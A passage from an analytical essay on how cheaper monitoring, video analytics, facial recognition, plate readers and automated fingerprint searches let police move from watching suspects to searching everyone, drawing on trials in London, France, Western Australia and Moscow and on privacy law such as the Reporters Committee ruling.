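While B/c is small, the police have to choose whom to watch. Using a team of cars to follow a resident picked at random will almost certainly waste $184,800, so they need a reason to suspect someone, such as a tip or a witness, before they start. Once B/c exceeds the population, they can record everybody and then search the records for anyone who looks suspicious, so the suspicion comes from the watching instead of preceding it.

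The law professor Elizabeth Joh (2016) wrote that police officers typically find leads by concentrating on particular suspects, whom they observe or hear about from witnesses and victims. New technologies, Joh argued, lower the cost of surveillance and make the police better able to identify suspicious people in the first place. This does more than increase the number of people watched. Residents whom nobody suspected used to be safe from being followed because the police had no reason to spend money on them, but they lose that protection when surveillance can come before suspicion.

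The model is crude. Even on small budgets, authorities sometimes check people they don't suspect, as in random tax audits. The effects of surveillance also don't change suddenly when B/c reaches the size of the population. With GPS devices, the police in the example could cover one resident in seven, enough to track every member of an opposition party. The model also leaves out fixed costs, as Bankston and Soltani did. If a system costs F to install, the authorities can watch (B − F)/c people. If installation costs $9 million and watching each person costs $1, a city with $8 million can watch nobody, while a city with $10 million can watch a million people, more than three times the population in the example.

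The budget argument gives a more specific reason to expect a threshold than the usual analogies do. Stanley compared automated monitoring to the freezing of water, the kind of parallel between physics and society that Anderson distrusted. The budget argument doesn't depend on that parallel. Even if the cost of monitoring falls smoothly for decades, investigators may switch within a few years from watching people they already suspect to watching people first and finding suspects among them.

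A trial in Western Australia partly reversed the usual order, in which suspicion comes before a search. For five months, police scanned faces in public places from marked vehicles and nearby posts and compared them with a list from police databases. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, gives 1,380,882 scans and 122 arrests. Civil Liberties Australia objected that the police had scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever". That was true of nearly everyone who walked past, but the people on the list were there because of something the police already knew, and the police said that they deleted all other images at once. Software that watches for unusual behaviour without a list would complete the reversal, because suspicion would then come only from the search.

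### Five thousand cameras

The same arithmetic applies to video. Suppose a city has 5,000 cameras and wants people to watch all of them day and night. If one person can follow four screens, the city needs 1,250 people at any moment. Covering nights, weekends and holidays takes about five shifts, so the total is about 6,250 staff. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $250 million a year.

No city does this. At AN2V's ratio of 50 to 100 cameras per operator, the same network would need 250 to 500 staff, costing $10 million to $20 million. These operators can check on reported trouble but can't watch the city.

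The software would cost far less than the people. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026) put the cost of having AI process the video from every surveillance camera in the United States at about $30 billion a year. Spread over the 70 million cameras in the employees' brief, this is about $430 a camera, or $2.1 million for the city's 5,000. The estimate is rough, and the price depends heavily on how many frames the software processes. Even if the true cost is ten times higher, the software would still cost less than a tenth as much as the 6,250 people.

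People can fairly disagree about which comparison to make. A city treasurer would compare the software with the 250 to 500 people a city might actually employ. By that measure it is only about five to nine times cheaper, which would not cross Bankston and Soltani's threshold. Most of the people who approve the purchase probably see it this way. But a staff of that size could not watch every camera all the time, as the software does. That would take 6,250 people, and the software is more than 100 times cheaper than employing them. A supplier who calls the software a modest saving may describe the city's accounts accurately and still leave out that the city can now watch every camera all the time.

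### The work that remains after an alert

The best reply to all this is that the arithmetic is right but leaves out part of the job. After an alert, someone still has to look at it, find the person and check who it is, which takes people and time. Bankston and Soltani explicitly left out the cost of reviewing or using location data, so their figures cannot settle the matter. On this view, the expensive step has moved from watching to follow-up, and the expense still protects people much as it did before.

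False alerts strengthen the reply. Suppose a million people walk past a facial recognition camera and ten of them are wanted. The software recognises nine of the ten, but it also wrongly matches one in every 10,000 innocent people, which produces about 100 false alerts. Only nine of the roughly 109 alerts, or about 8%, are correct. Nearly all of the police's follow-up therefore goes to people they were not looking for, which gives them a practical reason to limit the scanning.

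The 8% figure is low mainly because wanted people are rare. If 200 of the million were wanted, the same software would produce 180 correct alerts and the same 100 or so false ones, so 64% of alerts would be right. A longer list also produces more false matches, because the software compares each passing face with every face on the list. A list ten times as long will produce roughly ten times as many. A force that adds everyone with an unpaid parking ticket will therefore make more work for itself, which is a real restraint on expanding the list.

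Some recent systems perform much better than the one in the example. London's Metropolitan Police stated in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that more than three million faces had passed its cameras in the previous year, with 12 false alerts, or about one per 250,000 faces. At this rate, the million people in the example would produce four false alerts alongside the nine correct ones, so 69% of alerts would be correct.

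The share was higher still in Western Australia. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) reports that nine of 292 alerts were wrong, or 3.08%. The police divided the nine errors by all the faces scanned and gave an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputed that calculation, but both figures are useful. The police figure measures how likely the system is to wrongly flag a passer-by. Officers following up an alert need the 3.08% figure, because it shows how far they can trust the alert.

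In facial recognition, the share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on who walks past the cameras, as a trial at London railway stations shows. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The software had given one alert, which was false, so its error rate was very low per face scanned but 100% per alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by the end of the trial the force had spent £320,000 and scanned over 500,000 faces without an arrest that came directly from facial recognition. London still expanded its use of the technology, which suggests that cost alone does not restrain the police.

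Follow-up limits what the police can do with an AI layer, but it doesn't limit the scanning. In the example, if two officers spend half an hour on each alert, all 109 alerts take 109 hours of police time. That's about three weeks' work for one officer, after a search of a million people. As error rates fall, fewer hours are wasted. Follow-up can also take less police time if an alert leads to a fine in the post instead of a visit from two officers.

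### Who bears the cost of checking

The limit protects people best when the police bear the consequences of their own mistakes. With live cameras, an officer who receives an alert can usually compare the picture with the person standing there, and a wrong match takes a few minutes of both people's time. According to Bot Mutiny, the police commissioner in Western Australia said that none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest or a complaint. Each did lead to an encounter with the police, which is a small harm compared with an arrest, though the people stopped had done nothing to cause it.

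The same scarcity harms people when officers skip the checks to save time. Britain's police inspectorate found this in November 2026 when it examined retrospective facial recognition, in which investigators compare a face from existing footage with police photographs. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence, not evidence, and some made too few enquiries before acting on one. Others searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) explains that wrongful arrests followed in Jacksonville, Florida, when police treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest rather than as leads for an independent investigation.

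In these cases the work passed to the person arrested, who had to prove that the software was wrong. A defender of the incremental view may rightly say that witnesses also pick out the wrong man, and that careless officers arrested innocent people long before the software existed. But a witness usually chooses among a few people who were near the crime, while a search through a large collection of photographs can pick out someone who merely looks like the culprit and lives at the other end of the country. A larger collection contains more such people. A check that was useful when there was one suspect therefore becomes essential when the suspect comes from such a search.

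The burden may also fall unevenly. The British inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In one set of ten false alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, eight involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to show whether the system is biased, but a group that receives more false alerts will be harmed more when officers skip their checks.

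Limited capacity for follow-up protects people least from officials who already know whom they want to target. Stanley imagined an administration that gives the camera system a list of its enemies and asks for every instance of one of them kissing somebody, along with the other person's name. Following up on a few dozen enemies takes almost no work. Finding the footage was always the hard part, and with the old cameras an administration would have had to choose its targets in advance and pay people to trail them. With analysed recordings of everyone, it can wait until somebody becomes a nuisance and then look up what that person has been doing.

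## Cameras: from recording to searching

The administration that Stanley imagined could look up what an opponent had been doing only because software had already analysed the recordings. Such software is called video analytics, and it ranges from programs that detect smoke to programs that can track a particular person across a city.

### How footage becomes searchable

To a computer, an image is a grid of coloured dots called pixels. Stanley noted that even a minute of low-resolution video contains about half a billion of them. The software first has to find the objects among these pixels. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a law review article about American police cameras, gives the example of a dark door in a white wall. The program finds the door's edges where dark pixels meet light ones, and compares the outline with doors in its training images. It can then label the object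 and store the label with the camera, the time and the position in the image. Its training limits what it can recognise, so a program trained without images of scooters may label one a bicycle.

To find a particular person, the software needs more than a label such as "person". It compares embeddings, which are sets of numbers that describe people's appearance. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show how matching works. Suppose a wanted man's face has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two passers-by have (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). A common measure of likeness multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the results. The first passer-by scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, and the second scores 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48. A perfect match would score 1. The user sets a threshold, say 0.64, and the software reports anyone who scores above it. Raising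 the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more of the people the user is looking for.

Following someone from one camera to the next works in much the same way. The software compares embeddings of clothes, build and bags, because street cameras often don't show a face clearly. People make such matches easily, but in 2019 Stanley found that computers still had trouble with changes of light and angle and with people who were partly hidden. The time and location of each sighting help rule out wrong matches, since nobody can be at two junctions three kilometres apart within a minute.

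The last step is to let people search in ordinary words. A model trained on captioned pictures can turn both words and images into comparable embeddings, so "man with a violin case" becomes a list of numbers close to those for pictures of such men. The search compares this list with the stored ones without going through the video again. A town that deletes its video after a month but keeps the embeddings and labels therefore still has a record of who passed.

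### Watching, searching and alerts

Police mainly use these systems to watch live video, search past footage and receive alerts about unusual events. Live watching does not require analytics. An officer in a control room can move from camera to camera, as officers did before analytics, in what American police call a virtual patrol. If analytics is running in the background, the officer sees the same pictures, but the software also makes a searchable record of everyone in them. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* treats making this record as a separate act from watching, which seems right because the record remains after the officer stops watching.

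Detectives could already search past footage by rewinding the tape if they knew when and where a crime took place. Analytics lets them search all the cameras for a description and follow a suspect backwards in time. In Chicago, which has more than 32,000 linked cameras, police investigated an actor's report of an assault that no camera had recorded. They traced two suspects back through public and private cameras to where they had come from, identified them, and concluded that the actor had staged the attack.

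Using AI programs to search footage after a known crime is usually a change of degree, because detectives would have looked for the same person anyway. Searching for everybody who fits a description, with no particular crime in mind, is a new use. French law draws a similar line. CNIL notes that investigators need a magistrate's authorisation each time they run these programs on recorded video.

Alerts are the least developed of the three uses. Software can report movement in a park at night, or a lorry on a riverbank where somebody has been dumping waste. Unusual activity is harder to define in advance across a whole city, and police have mostly used alerts in places where nothing should be moving.

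The same product can often do several of these things. When CNIL inspected eight French towns, it found video analysis being used to count pedestrians and cyclists, search recordings for judicial investigations, and detect illegal parking and gatherings of people. It sent six of the towns formal notices to end the breaches it had found.

### What language models added

Older analytics could recognise only the objects and events on a fixed list, and adding one meant collecting and labelling many more pictures. Vision-language models, which combine image recognition with the general knowledge of a language model, removed much of this work. Stanley explained in a later article that such a model might find a zebra in a video without having been trained on pictures of one, because its training text describes a zebra as like a horse with stripes. Users can also ask for alerts in plain words. Stanley's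 examples include an alert if children walk on the lawn and another if a Black man enters the neighbourhood.

Stanley put the cost of analysing video with a model such as Google's Gemini at only about 10 cents an hour, or $876 a year for a camera that runs continuously. *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (2025) describes using vision-language models to read license plates and recognise the make and model of cars in ordinary video, including blurry footage recorded by members of the public. An ordinary street camera could therefore do some of the work of a dedicated plate reader.

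These systems have made bad mistakes. IPVM, a firm that analyses the surveillance industry, tested one and called some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". Researchers also showed home camera footage to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and asked whether a crime was taking place and whether to call the police. The models gave different answers about the same events. All three are now several generations old, and newer models surely identify what footage shows more accurately. Their answers may still differ, though, since people also disagree about what looks suspicious.

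Open-ended requests make it harder to say what anyone has approved. A council can debate a list of eight events, as the French parliament did. But if the software accepts any request an operator can type, the list has no effect unless someone also restricts what operators may ask for. A camera with this ability has a new use, and often the original reason for accepting it no longer holds, even if its owner has so far asked only about abandoned bags.

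### How much operators notice

Supporters and critics of analytics both say that people are bad at watching screens, and they often repeat the 20-minute limit that Stanley cited. It comes from a 1999 guide to security technology for American schools, written by Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories for the Justice Department's research arm. Green attributed the finding to experiments at Sandia about 20 years earlier but gave no figures from them. The claim may well be true of someone who stares at quiet screens for hours, but the guide is weak evidence for an exact limit of 20 minutes.

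Published experiments show a similar but smaller effect. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance changed little after that. Watching a pointer is duller than watching a street on camera, and a camera operator can also zoom in and talk to colleagues.

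A study of real control rooms suggests that what operators choose to watch matters at least as much as how tired they are. Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong observed British operators for nearly 600 hours for *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* (1999). The operators singled out people or groups almost 900 times, which led to 45 deployments of police or guards and 12 arrests. In more than a third of cases the researchers could see no obvious reason for the choice, which supports AN2V's complaint about curious or prejudiced operators. The operators' record is weak enough that software that makes many mistakes might still be an improvement.

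### The French trial

France tested this under a May 2023 law that allowed software to monitor large gatherings and nearby transport for the eight kinds of event on CNIL's list. The law barred the software from using facial recognition or comparing the images with other files, and it required staff to check each alert before acting on it. In an early test at a Depeche Mode concert in Paris, CNIL observed that the software could check crowd density and detect people entering prohibited areas.

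The official evaluation, by a committee under the senior judge Christian Vigouroux, was less favourable when it appeared in early 2025. The software was fairly good at detecting people in prohibited areas and movement in the wrong direction. Its results on crowd density varied with the site and camera position, and it had trouble counting people standing close together. It did badly on abandoned objects because it confused them with things like benches and cleaning equipment. Of 270 such alerts at the national railway, SNCF, 62% were false and only 21 were useful. For crowd movements, falls, fires and weapons, the results were either poor or too few to judge.

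Most of these uses are changes of degree. An operator who saw a fire or a dangerous crush would have reported it anyway, and nobody relied on operators missing one. Detecting abandoned bags and weapons is closer to a change of character, because the software has to inspect what everybody is carrying. The human check meant that a person could still refuse, and the ban on facial recognition prevented the most obvious new use. Parliament also passed a law for the trial, so the organisers did not have to rely on the old permission for the cameras.

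The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it to 2027 in a law on transport security, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then put an extension to the end of 2027 into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Officials evidently remained interested despite a weak evaluation, perhaps because they expected the software to improve.

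### License plate readers and crime

Unlike the French cameras, most license plate readers are new devices that make a searchable record from the start. A reader photographs each passing vehicle, reads its plate, and stores the time and place. Flock Safety, one of several American suppliers, has about 120,000 cameras, which produce some 20 billion scans a month, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. The system compares each plate with a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles and alerts the police to a match. It also keeps the scans of all other vehicles for later searches.

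The best evidence on crime is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists and former police officers. As they explained in City Journal, they knew the month in which each of 216 police agencies switched on its first fixed camera, and compared crime there with crime at agencies without the cameras. (They mention 1,800 comparison agencies, while the Reason Foundation gives 3,108.) Vehicle theft fell by about 11% over the following year relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, which makes a general improvement in policing a less likely explanation. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) states that the company supplied the installation data but did not fund or influence the research.

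The other effects were smaller or less certain. Police cleared about 16% more vehicle thefts through arrests, but the increase began before the cameras were switched on, probably because some departments bought them as part of a wider effort against car theft. Police nationally cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts in 2023, so a 16% increase would mean about one more solved case per 100 thefts. The police did not recover a larger share of stolen vehicles, but they typically recovered them about six hours sooner.

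Earlier studies were less encouraging, although many tested older equipment. In two randomised experiments, police used plate readers on patrol cars in places with many car thefts. One found no detectable effect on theft. The other, which the Police Executive Research Forum ran with a four-car unit in Mesa, Arizona, led to more recoveries and arrests but no fall in theft. In a study of fixed cameras in Charlotte, North Carolina, police seemed to solve more robberies and car thefts where there were more cameras, but the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers allowed for differences between cases.

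Advocates often cite Atlantic City, New Jersey. Works in Progress' *A cop's case for Flock* reports that average monthly vehicle thefts fell by 20% there after the network expanded, and fatal shootings by almost 40%. But the city started another crime programme in the same month, so nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused. Flock's claim that its readers help to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States is also doubtful. One of the academics who oversaw the study behind the claim has since questioned how it was done, according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

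License plate readers probably reduce car theft somewhat, but there is little evidence about their effect on other crimes. Checking plates against a hot list is mostly a change of degree. Police officers have long called in the plates of suspicious cars, and the effort this took limited how many they checked, which mainly helped car thieves. Checking every car is also mostly a change of degree, as long as the system deletes the scans that do not match.

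Keeping the plate scans passes more of the tests. A record of where every driver has been is a new use, and it removes the expense that stopped police from following people without a good reason. In Brown County, Wisconsin, plate readers helped deputies find the car of a man wanted on a warrant. The same search showed repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. The deputies cited these lawful trips as part of their grounds for searching the car for drugs. If a town accepted the readers as a way to find stolen cars, its original reason also doesn't justify using them this way.

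The stored scans also remove the chance that a colleague will refuse to help. A police chief who wanted officers to follow a former girlfriend would have had to explain the order to them. One chief in Georgia ran an ex-girlfriend's plates about 600 times. According to City Journal, The Washington Post found at least 50 officers who had been accused of misusing plate readers. Officers abused police databases long before plate readers, as Mourtgos and Adams point out, but those databases did not usually contain a person's movements. Search logs can replace some of the lost scrutiny if officers fill them in properly. In one Missouri city, 85% of searches had a one-word explanation and fewer than 3% referred to a criminal case.

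Mistakes also occur when the cameras read plates correctly. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such searches, documented 31 cases in which police stopped innocent drivers because of errors involving plate readers. The camera had misread the plate in only about a third of them. Most of the rest were human errors, such as entering the wrong number. Tokson (2026) writes in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that more than 80 American cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers, and that some courts have begun to rule against searches without a warrant.

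### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police also compare passers-by with a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's research service, counted 2,077 alerts for 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and 962 arrests. Police scanned about three million faces, roughly 3,100 for each arrest. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

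The Metropolitan Police normally uses vans for live facial recognition, but from October 2025 to March 2026 it mounted cameras on lampposts and other existing structures in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them, and police made 173 arrests, or one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met's own *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* adds that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. Without a comparison with similar areas, it's unclear whether the cameras caused the fall. The arrests are better evidence that the system finds wanted people, though some of them would have been caught anyway.

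The most detailed source for 2026 is the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which logs each operation. The first four, on 6 and 8 January, scanned about 61,000 faces against a watchlist of some 16,800 people and led to 33 alerts and 15 arrests. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) gives 1.7 million scans and only 44 arrests for the first four months of the year, but the arrest figure is hard to believe if police made a third of those arrests in two days.

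None of the 33 alerts was a confirmed error, yet 14 led to no action. Officers were evidently still deciding what to do about a match, so the system does not pass the test of lost refusal. It does pass the tests of new use and lost limit, because no force could pay enough officers to compare every shopper with 16,800 photographs. The reason for allowing it may still hold. Police put up signs, and a court found the force's policy lawful, so the force does not have to rely on people's past acceptance of ordinary cameras. It would have to rely on that acceptance if it ran facial recognition on the city's existing street cameras without asking anyone. The force plans fixed cameras in the West End by the end of 2026, and its commissioner, Mark Rowley, also wants AI to analyse ordinary camera footage.

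### Moscow

Police in Moscow used facial recognition on an existing camera network to find protesters. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of the jailed activist Konstantin Kotov holding a banner. Police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

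In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. He could not prove that police had used facial recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record it. The judges accepted that police had used it, partly because it was hard to explain otherwise how they found him so quickly, and the government did not deny it. The court also held that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society. Russia had already left the European human rights system, so the judgment had little practical effect there.

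Glukhin's case was one of many. *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (Reuters, 2023) reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. The system passes the tests of new use and lost limit for the same reasons as London's. It also passes the test of failed reason, to the extent that Muscovites accepted the cameras as protection against crime. Whether it passes the test of lost refusal is less clear, because an officer still has to make the arrest. But that officer may see only an alert about a wanted person, whereas detectives who had to spend days looking for a man with a cardboard figure would have known why they were looking for him.

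London's police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time in May 2026, to look for people on a watchlist at a far-right march. Courts and journalists can examine how the police compile that list. This scrutiny is a protection that the technology itself does not provide, and a force could add peaceful protesters to the list without changing the cameras.

### Ring's doorbells

In 2025, Amazon's Ring announced Search Party, a feature that helps find lost dogs by searching footage from cameras people had already bought for their homes. A dog's owner posts a picture in Ring's app, and software checks recent footage from participating outdoor cameras nearby for a similar dog. If it finds one, it notifies the camera's owner, who decides whether to share the video. Ring turned the feature on by default for eligible cameras, so owners who did not want it had to switch it off.

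An advertisement during the Super Bowl in February 2026 presented this as a way to find lost dogs, but many viewers saw a neighbourhood surveillance network. Critics pointed out that a system that could search for a dog could also search for a person, and that Ring was planning to work with Flock, the supplier of plate readers. Ring replied that the feature was not designed to look for people. Within days it cancelled the plan with Flock but kept Search Party. It said that the work with Flock would take more time and resources than expected, and that no customer's video had gone to Flock.

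When used to search for lost dogs, the feature passes the test of new use, since pet owners could not previously have searched the footage of a whole neighbourhood. It does not pass the test of lost limit, because the difficulty of searching footage for dogs protected no one, and camera owners can still refuse to share. It is more doubtful whether the feature fits the owner's reason for having the camera. Someone who bought a doorbell to see who was at the door had not agreed to join a search, and a setting that is on by default is weak evidence of agreement. A search for people would also remove a limit that protects passers-by, who cannot switch the feature off.

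## Records: from separate files to searchable profiles

Ring let people benefit from a search of footage that strangers already had. Police forces had done something similar with fingerprint cards 40 years earlier. Each card held the ten inked prints of someone they had arrested, and clerks filed the cards by fingerprint pattern. When a man in custody gave a false name, a clerk could take his prints and work out where a matching card would be filed. The clerk couldn't do that with half a thumbprint that a burglar had left on a window.

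### Fingerprints from crime scenes

In the early 1960s the FBI had ten-finger print cards for about 15 million people. According to Moses, Higgins and colleagues in *Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS)*, its staff checked about 30,000 new cards a day against them, averaging 3.3 cards an hour each. That would take more than 1,100 people working eight-hour shifts. Computers made these searches far cheaper, but the FBI already did them routinely, so the change was one of degree.

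Police could do much less with a single print from an unknown person. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Fingered by the police computer*, a manager of California's fingerprint system recalled that "you'd just file it" and wait for a suspect. In 1987, Philadelphia detectives could still submit a print only if they could also suggest a suspect whose card was on file. *The Philadelphia Scene Team Experiment* (Seamon, 1990) describes two detectives who spent most of a year visiting burglary scenes. They lifted prints at 181 scenes and solved ten cases with them. Automated systems elsewhere were matching 20 to 25% of such prints, a rate that might have meant about 40 cases at the same scenes.

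An automated system scans a print and marks the points where a ridge ends or splits. It compares the arrangement of these points with stored arrangements and lists the closest candidates for an examiner to check. One print is enough because the computer can search the whole collection. The Press reported in *Computerised fingerprint system 'revolutionary'* (1987) that the computer could compare 500 to 600 prints a second. San Francisco had 300,000 prints on file, and Garfinkel reported in *Advances in Automated Detection of Fingerprints* (1988) that identifying someone from a single print took about seven minutes.

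San Francisco's system went online in February 1984. Ken Moses, a police inspector there, had been comparing a killer's print with fingerprint cards in his spare time since 1978. The computer matched it in four minutes and ten seconds, and the man pleaded guilty. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the city's police solved 816 cases with crime-scene prints in 1984, up from 58 the year before. California's statewide system followed in 1985. It was first used on a smudged print from a car linked to the "Night Stalker" murders. Time reported that the system took three minutes to match the print to Richard Ramirez, a drifter with a record of drug and car-theft arrests.

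Searching every burglar's print against the whole file was a new use of the records, although for the worst crimes the computer mostly sped up a search that police could already do by hand. Moses recalled in Government Technology's *The Latent Potential of Latent Prints* that police had once caught a murderer by going through the cards for three months, during which the man raped four or five more women. Nobody could do that for a burglary. California's attorney general estimated that one specialist would need 67 years to search three million records by hand for a single print, according to *Computer Chronicles Revisited 56*, a summary of a television programme from the period. If San Francisco counted its records in the same way, each search there would have taken nearly seven years. About one print in five found a match, so 816 solved cases suggest some 4,000 searches, or 27,000 years of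 work. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, no city would have paid for it.

Most of the evidence from San Francisco comes from Moses, who campaigned for the system and was later the lead author of the chapter describing its success. Along with the computer, the city set up a round-the-clock crime scene unit and told patrol officers to notify it of any felony that might have left prints, so there were more prints to search. The first matches also included a backlog of old cases. Moses told the Monitor that imprisoning 1,452 burglars would prevent at least 100,000 burglaries the next year. That can't be right for San Francisco, because a chart in the chapter shows no more than 7,000 burglaries in any half-year. Burglary did fall by about a quarter, but Moses and colleagues advise reading those figures narrowly. Still, the rise in solved cases is too large for these caveats to explain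 away, and Philadelphia's results show how many prints went to waste without a computer.

Few people objected to the new use, then or since. The old difficulty of searching had mainly protected burglars, an examiner still confirmed each match, and the police had originally taken the prints to identify criminals. San Francisco's voters had also approved the automated search itself. After the mayor vetoed the purchase three times, supporters put it on the ballot in 1982, and 80% voted yes. Harder questions arose over whose prints to include. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, in *Automated Fingerprint Identification Systems* (1987), listed the fingerprinting of juveniles and the later use of prints from people who had only applied for a job or a license. People who gave prints to become teachers, for example, had not expected them to be checked in every burglary search.

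### Practical obscurity

Paper files also protected people whom nobody suspected of anything. Practical obscurity is the protection people have when facts about them are public but hard to find or combine. The phrase became well known through the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989).

A CBS journalist and a press-freedom group asked the FBI for its criminal history summaries, or "rap sheets", on the Medico brothers. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described the family's company as dominated by organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press recounts that the FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but refused to release the rap sheet of Charles Medico, who was alive. The journalists wanted only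 information that was already public, and argued that a list of arrests, charges and convictions could not be private because these are public events.

This was AN2V's argument in another setting, since the summary contained nothing that the separate records did not. The justices rejected it. They saw a vast difference between records that might turn up in a search of courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country, and a computerised summary of them in one place. State law supported the distinction, since 47 of the 50 states substantially limited access to criminal history summaries even though the events in them were on the public record. The court held that private citizens' rap sheets are exempt as a category from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, so courts do not have to weigh each case.

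All nine justices ruled for the government, but two of them thought this rule too rigid because it might hide a congressional candidate's tax-fraud conviction. Obscurity can also keep journalists from finding such information. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the ruling a "strikingly broad victory for the Government", which had won, among other things, the ability to keep such records secret.

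The justices were interpreting a statute about disclosure to the public, not the Constitution. Their decision does not restrain government databases, although it is often quoted as if it did. They kept Medico's summary from journalists but left the FBI with its summaries of 24 million people, which it could go on sharing with police forces, courts and some employers. The ruling does not cover an agency that compiles records for its own use, but the reasoning still applies, since compiling makes the same difference whoever reads the records.

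### How harmless facts become sensitive

Combining records can also reveal something that no single record contains. Suppose a hospital publishes a list of treatments without names, but with each patient's postal code, date of birth and sex. If one patient's postal code has 10,000 residents, about 5,000 of them are of the same sex. If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 62 were born in the same year as the patient, and on average 62/365, or 0.17, other people share the exact date of birth. The chance that nobody else shares all three details is then e^(−0.17), or about 84%. Anyone with a voter list that gives names beside the same details can probably link the patient's name to the treatment.

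*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showing that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. It also cites the re-identification of anonymous Netflix users from a handful of film ratings. Details like a birth date or a liking for an obscure western are not very secret, but each rules out most of the remaining candidates.

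Once records are linked to a named person, software can draw conclusions from them. Suppose an employer's file shows that a woman has been away every other Thursday, a car park outside a hospital recorded her number plate on those days, and a shop has a record of selling her a wig. Together these records suggest chemotherapy, although nobody who kept them thought of them as medical. The conclusion may be wrong, because she might be driving a sick neighbour to appointments and have bought the wig for an amateur play. If her profile stores the guess as a fact, she has no chance to correct it.

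### What Westin and Baker found

People began to fear this kind of compilation as soon as large organisations bought computers. The first nationwide American study of the question found that it mostly wasn't happening. Alan Westin, a professor of public law, and Michael Baker, a sociologist, published the study as *Databanks in a Free Society* in 1972, after three years of research for the National Academy of Sciences. According to Westin's summary in Computers and Automation (1973), their team visited 55 of the most advanced computer users, including the FBI, the Social Security Administration and the Bank of America, and received survey replies from more than 1,500 organisations.

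Critics had predicted that computers would lead organisations to collect more intrusive information, merge separate files and share them more widely. At the vast majority of the places it visited, the team found none of this yet. Managers had generally kept the rules they used for paper records, and computers had not changed whether people could inspect their files. Organisations that treated people impersonally had usually done so when their records were on paper too.

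This is serious evidence for the incremental view because the team had looked inside the organisations. Westin complained that many of the critics had not properly researched the systems they wrote about. He also thought exaggeration was dangerous, because people who believe they have already lost their privacy may stop defending it.

The study's description of 1972 may well have been accurate, but some of the continuity it found came from practical obstacles rather than policies. Merging files was difficult, and even the most computerised organisations kept their most sensitive information on paper. These limits protected people, although nobody had intended them to. Databases have since made merging routine, and a language model can read caseworkers' notes that a 1972 computer could not use. An organisation could follow every rule that Westin and Baker recorded and still know far more about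 people than it did in 1972.

Their forecast has held up better than their finding. They expected no radical change in computers during the 1970s, but they expected sharing to become easier and cheaper and wanted clear legal boundaries before that happened. Others came to agree. The *Transmittal Letter to Secretary* of a federal advisory committee, written in 1973, says that most members felt no urgency at first but grew concerned as they heard from more than 100 witnesses. In 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act. *Senate Report No. 93-1183* described an earlier version as a way to make federal agencies follow certain rules when they computerise, use and disclose personal information. The Act generally stops one agency from giving a person's record to another without that person's consent, but it has a dozen or so exceptions, including one for "routine uses" that agencies announce themselves.

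### Searching driver's license photographs

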